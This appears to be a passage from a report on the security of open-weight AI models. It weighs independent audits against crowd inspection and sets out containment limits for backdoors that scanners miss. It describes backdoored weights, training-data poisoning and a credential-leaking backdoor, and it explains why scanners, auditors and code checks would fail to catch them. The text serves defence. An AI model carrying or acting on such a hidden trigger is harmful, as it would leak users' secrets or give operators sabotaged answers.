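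Companies also seem more confident about provenance than their records justify. In a survey commissioned by JFrog (2026), which sells software for managing such records, 59 per cent of organisations reported full visibility of provenance, yet 48 per cent needed a week or more to produce proof for an audit. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least 7 per cent reported both. Katsoff-Sitton, in *The Governance Gap Between Your Policy and Your Pipeline*, calls the wider pattern an "illusion of mastery". The records may still be accurate, but a company that needs a week to trace its models will also need a week to find out which systems use a model that has been tampered with. Training data is even harder to trace. *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* counted only 0.46 explicitly tracked datasets per model.

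Security isn't a leading concern when people choose a model. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, only about a fifth of publishers and a fifth of users put vulnerabilities in weights or code among their top three worries. In IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*, Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint blames haste for people "not fully inspecting" the models they bring in.

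None of these figures measures how many companies look for backdoors in the weights. The number is probably small, since the methods are new and the surveys find gaps in much simpler checks. If an attacker changes only the weights, the chance that a customer checks for the change may therefore be far lower than 64 per cent.

### Should companies rely on independent auditors?

More companies will soon face this work. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* cites a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Most of them will adopt the same few base models, so separate reviews would duplicate much effort. If 5,000 companies use one model and each spends \$800 on a day's review, together they spend \$4 million and learn little. They could instead split the cost of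 a single \$100,000 audit, at \$20 each.

Auditors could also examine evidence that customers never receive, such as a developer's training data, access logs and intermediate versions of the model. They could use it to investigate whether an insider changed the weights before the developer signed them, which no customer could detect from outside. Semgrep argues that AI developers shouldn't certify their own security, just as software companies don't, particularly because developers can fine-tune a model to pass a benchmark.

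But an auditor with the same scanner would miss the same backdoors. Even with access to the training data, 250 poisoned documents would be hard to find among hundreds of millions. The audit would apply to only one version of a model, and nobody is likely to pay for an audit of each of the many derivatives on Hugging Face. If the developer pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason not to search thoroughly.

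The case for doing without appointed auditors rests on the number of people who can examine an open model. Mazin Gilbert, executive director of the Agentic AI Foundation, tells Cybernews that the vulnerabilities of open models are visible to everyone and that this allows people to fix them. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* makes a similar argument for open tools, which many defenders can inspect and improve. If 20 companies examined a model independently and each had a 5 per cent chance of finding its backdoor, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

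$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\text{ per cent}.$$

But if all 20 ran the same scanner with the same settings, the chance would stay close to 5 per cent. They would also have to publish what they found. And Gilbert's argument suits flaws in code better than backdoors in weights, which nobody can find just by reading the weights, even when they are open to everyone.

Auditors seem most useful for the base models that thousands of companies share, where the important evidence is inside the developer's systems. They offer little help with obscure derivative models, which a small company is better off avoiding.

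### Limiting what a missed backdoor can do

A backdoor in the weights can change only the model's output. The surrounding software determines whether that output can delete a file or send a password to an attacker. ProjectDiscovery's researchers warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" a backdoor like their credential-leaking one. But that attack works only if the model can access credentials and has a way to send them out, so a company can block it by removing either one, even without knowing that the backdoor exists.

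| Hidden behaviour | Ordinary limit | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sending passwords or files to an outsider | No credentials in the model's environment, and connections only to approved addresses | Leaks through an approved service or in the answer itself |
| Running a malicious program | An isolated machine and a short list of permitted commands | Misuse of the permitted commands |
| Deleting or altering files | Read-only access, backups and approval for deletions | Harmful edits that a person approves |
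| Transferring money | A spending limit, and a person who releases each payment | Payments that look normal |
| Giving wrong advice or writing insecure code | None, because answering is the model's job | Nearly all of it |

The manufacturer's assistant is easy to contain. It only needs to read the manuals and write answers, so it can run without internet access, passwords or permission to change files. The search software should return only documents that the user is already allowed to see. Otherwise, an employee who knew the trigger could use the model to obtain confidential text. A coding agent is harder to contain because it has to edit files, run programs and often download software.

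These limits are ordinary IT security, and a small company's engineer can usually set them up in a few days, but many companies haven't done so. JFrog reports that only 57 per cent of organisations use automated controls to govern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, while the rest rely on lists maintained by hand. It also found that 18 per cent don't actively govern the tools in their developers' environments. The guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA recommends access restrictions, limits on the number of requests, filters on input and output, and human oversight, partly because a company can update these faster than it can replace a model.

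Permissions cannot prevent harm from a wrong torque setting, because the tampered model only sends an ordinary sentence to a technician who is entitled to read it, and the harm occurs when the technician tightens the bolt. The company has to check the content. For example, the assistant could display the manual page beside each answer, and technicians could take the number from the page. The company could also ask a second, unrelated model and compare the two numbers, since a backdoor in one is unlikely to produce the same error in the other. This doubles the computing cost, and both models would still repeat a false figure planted in the manual.

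Insecure code is easier to check automatically, because analysis programs scan for known faults whether a backdoor or an ordinary mistake caused them. BetaNews' *Less than a quarter of organizations are securing AI-generated code* reports on a Black Duck study in which 95 per cent of organisations relied on AI tools to generate code and 76 per cent checked it for security risks. An attacker who knows which analysis program a company uses can aim for faults that the program doesn't detect.

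Biased advice is the hardest to catch. If a model recommends one supplier slightly too often when a certain product comes up, each recommendation may be defensible on its own. The company would notice the bias only by collecting hundreds of recommendations and comparing them with those of another model or an experienced buyer. Few companies would do that unless they already had reason to suspect the model.
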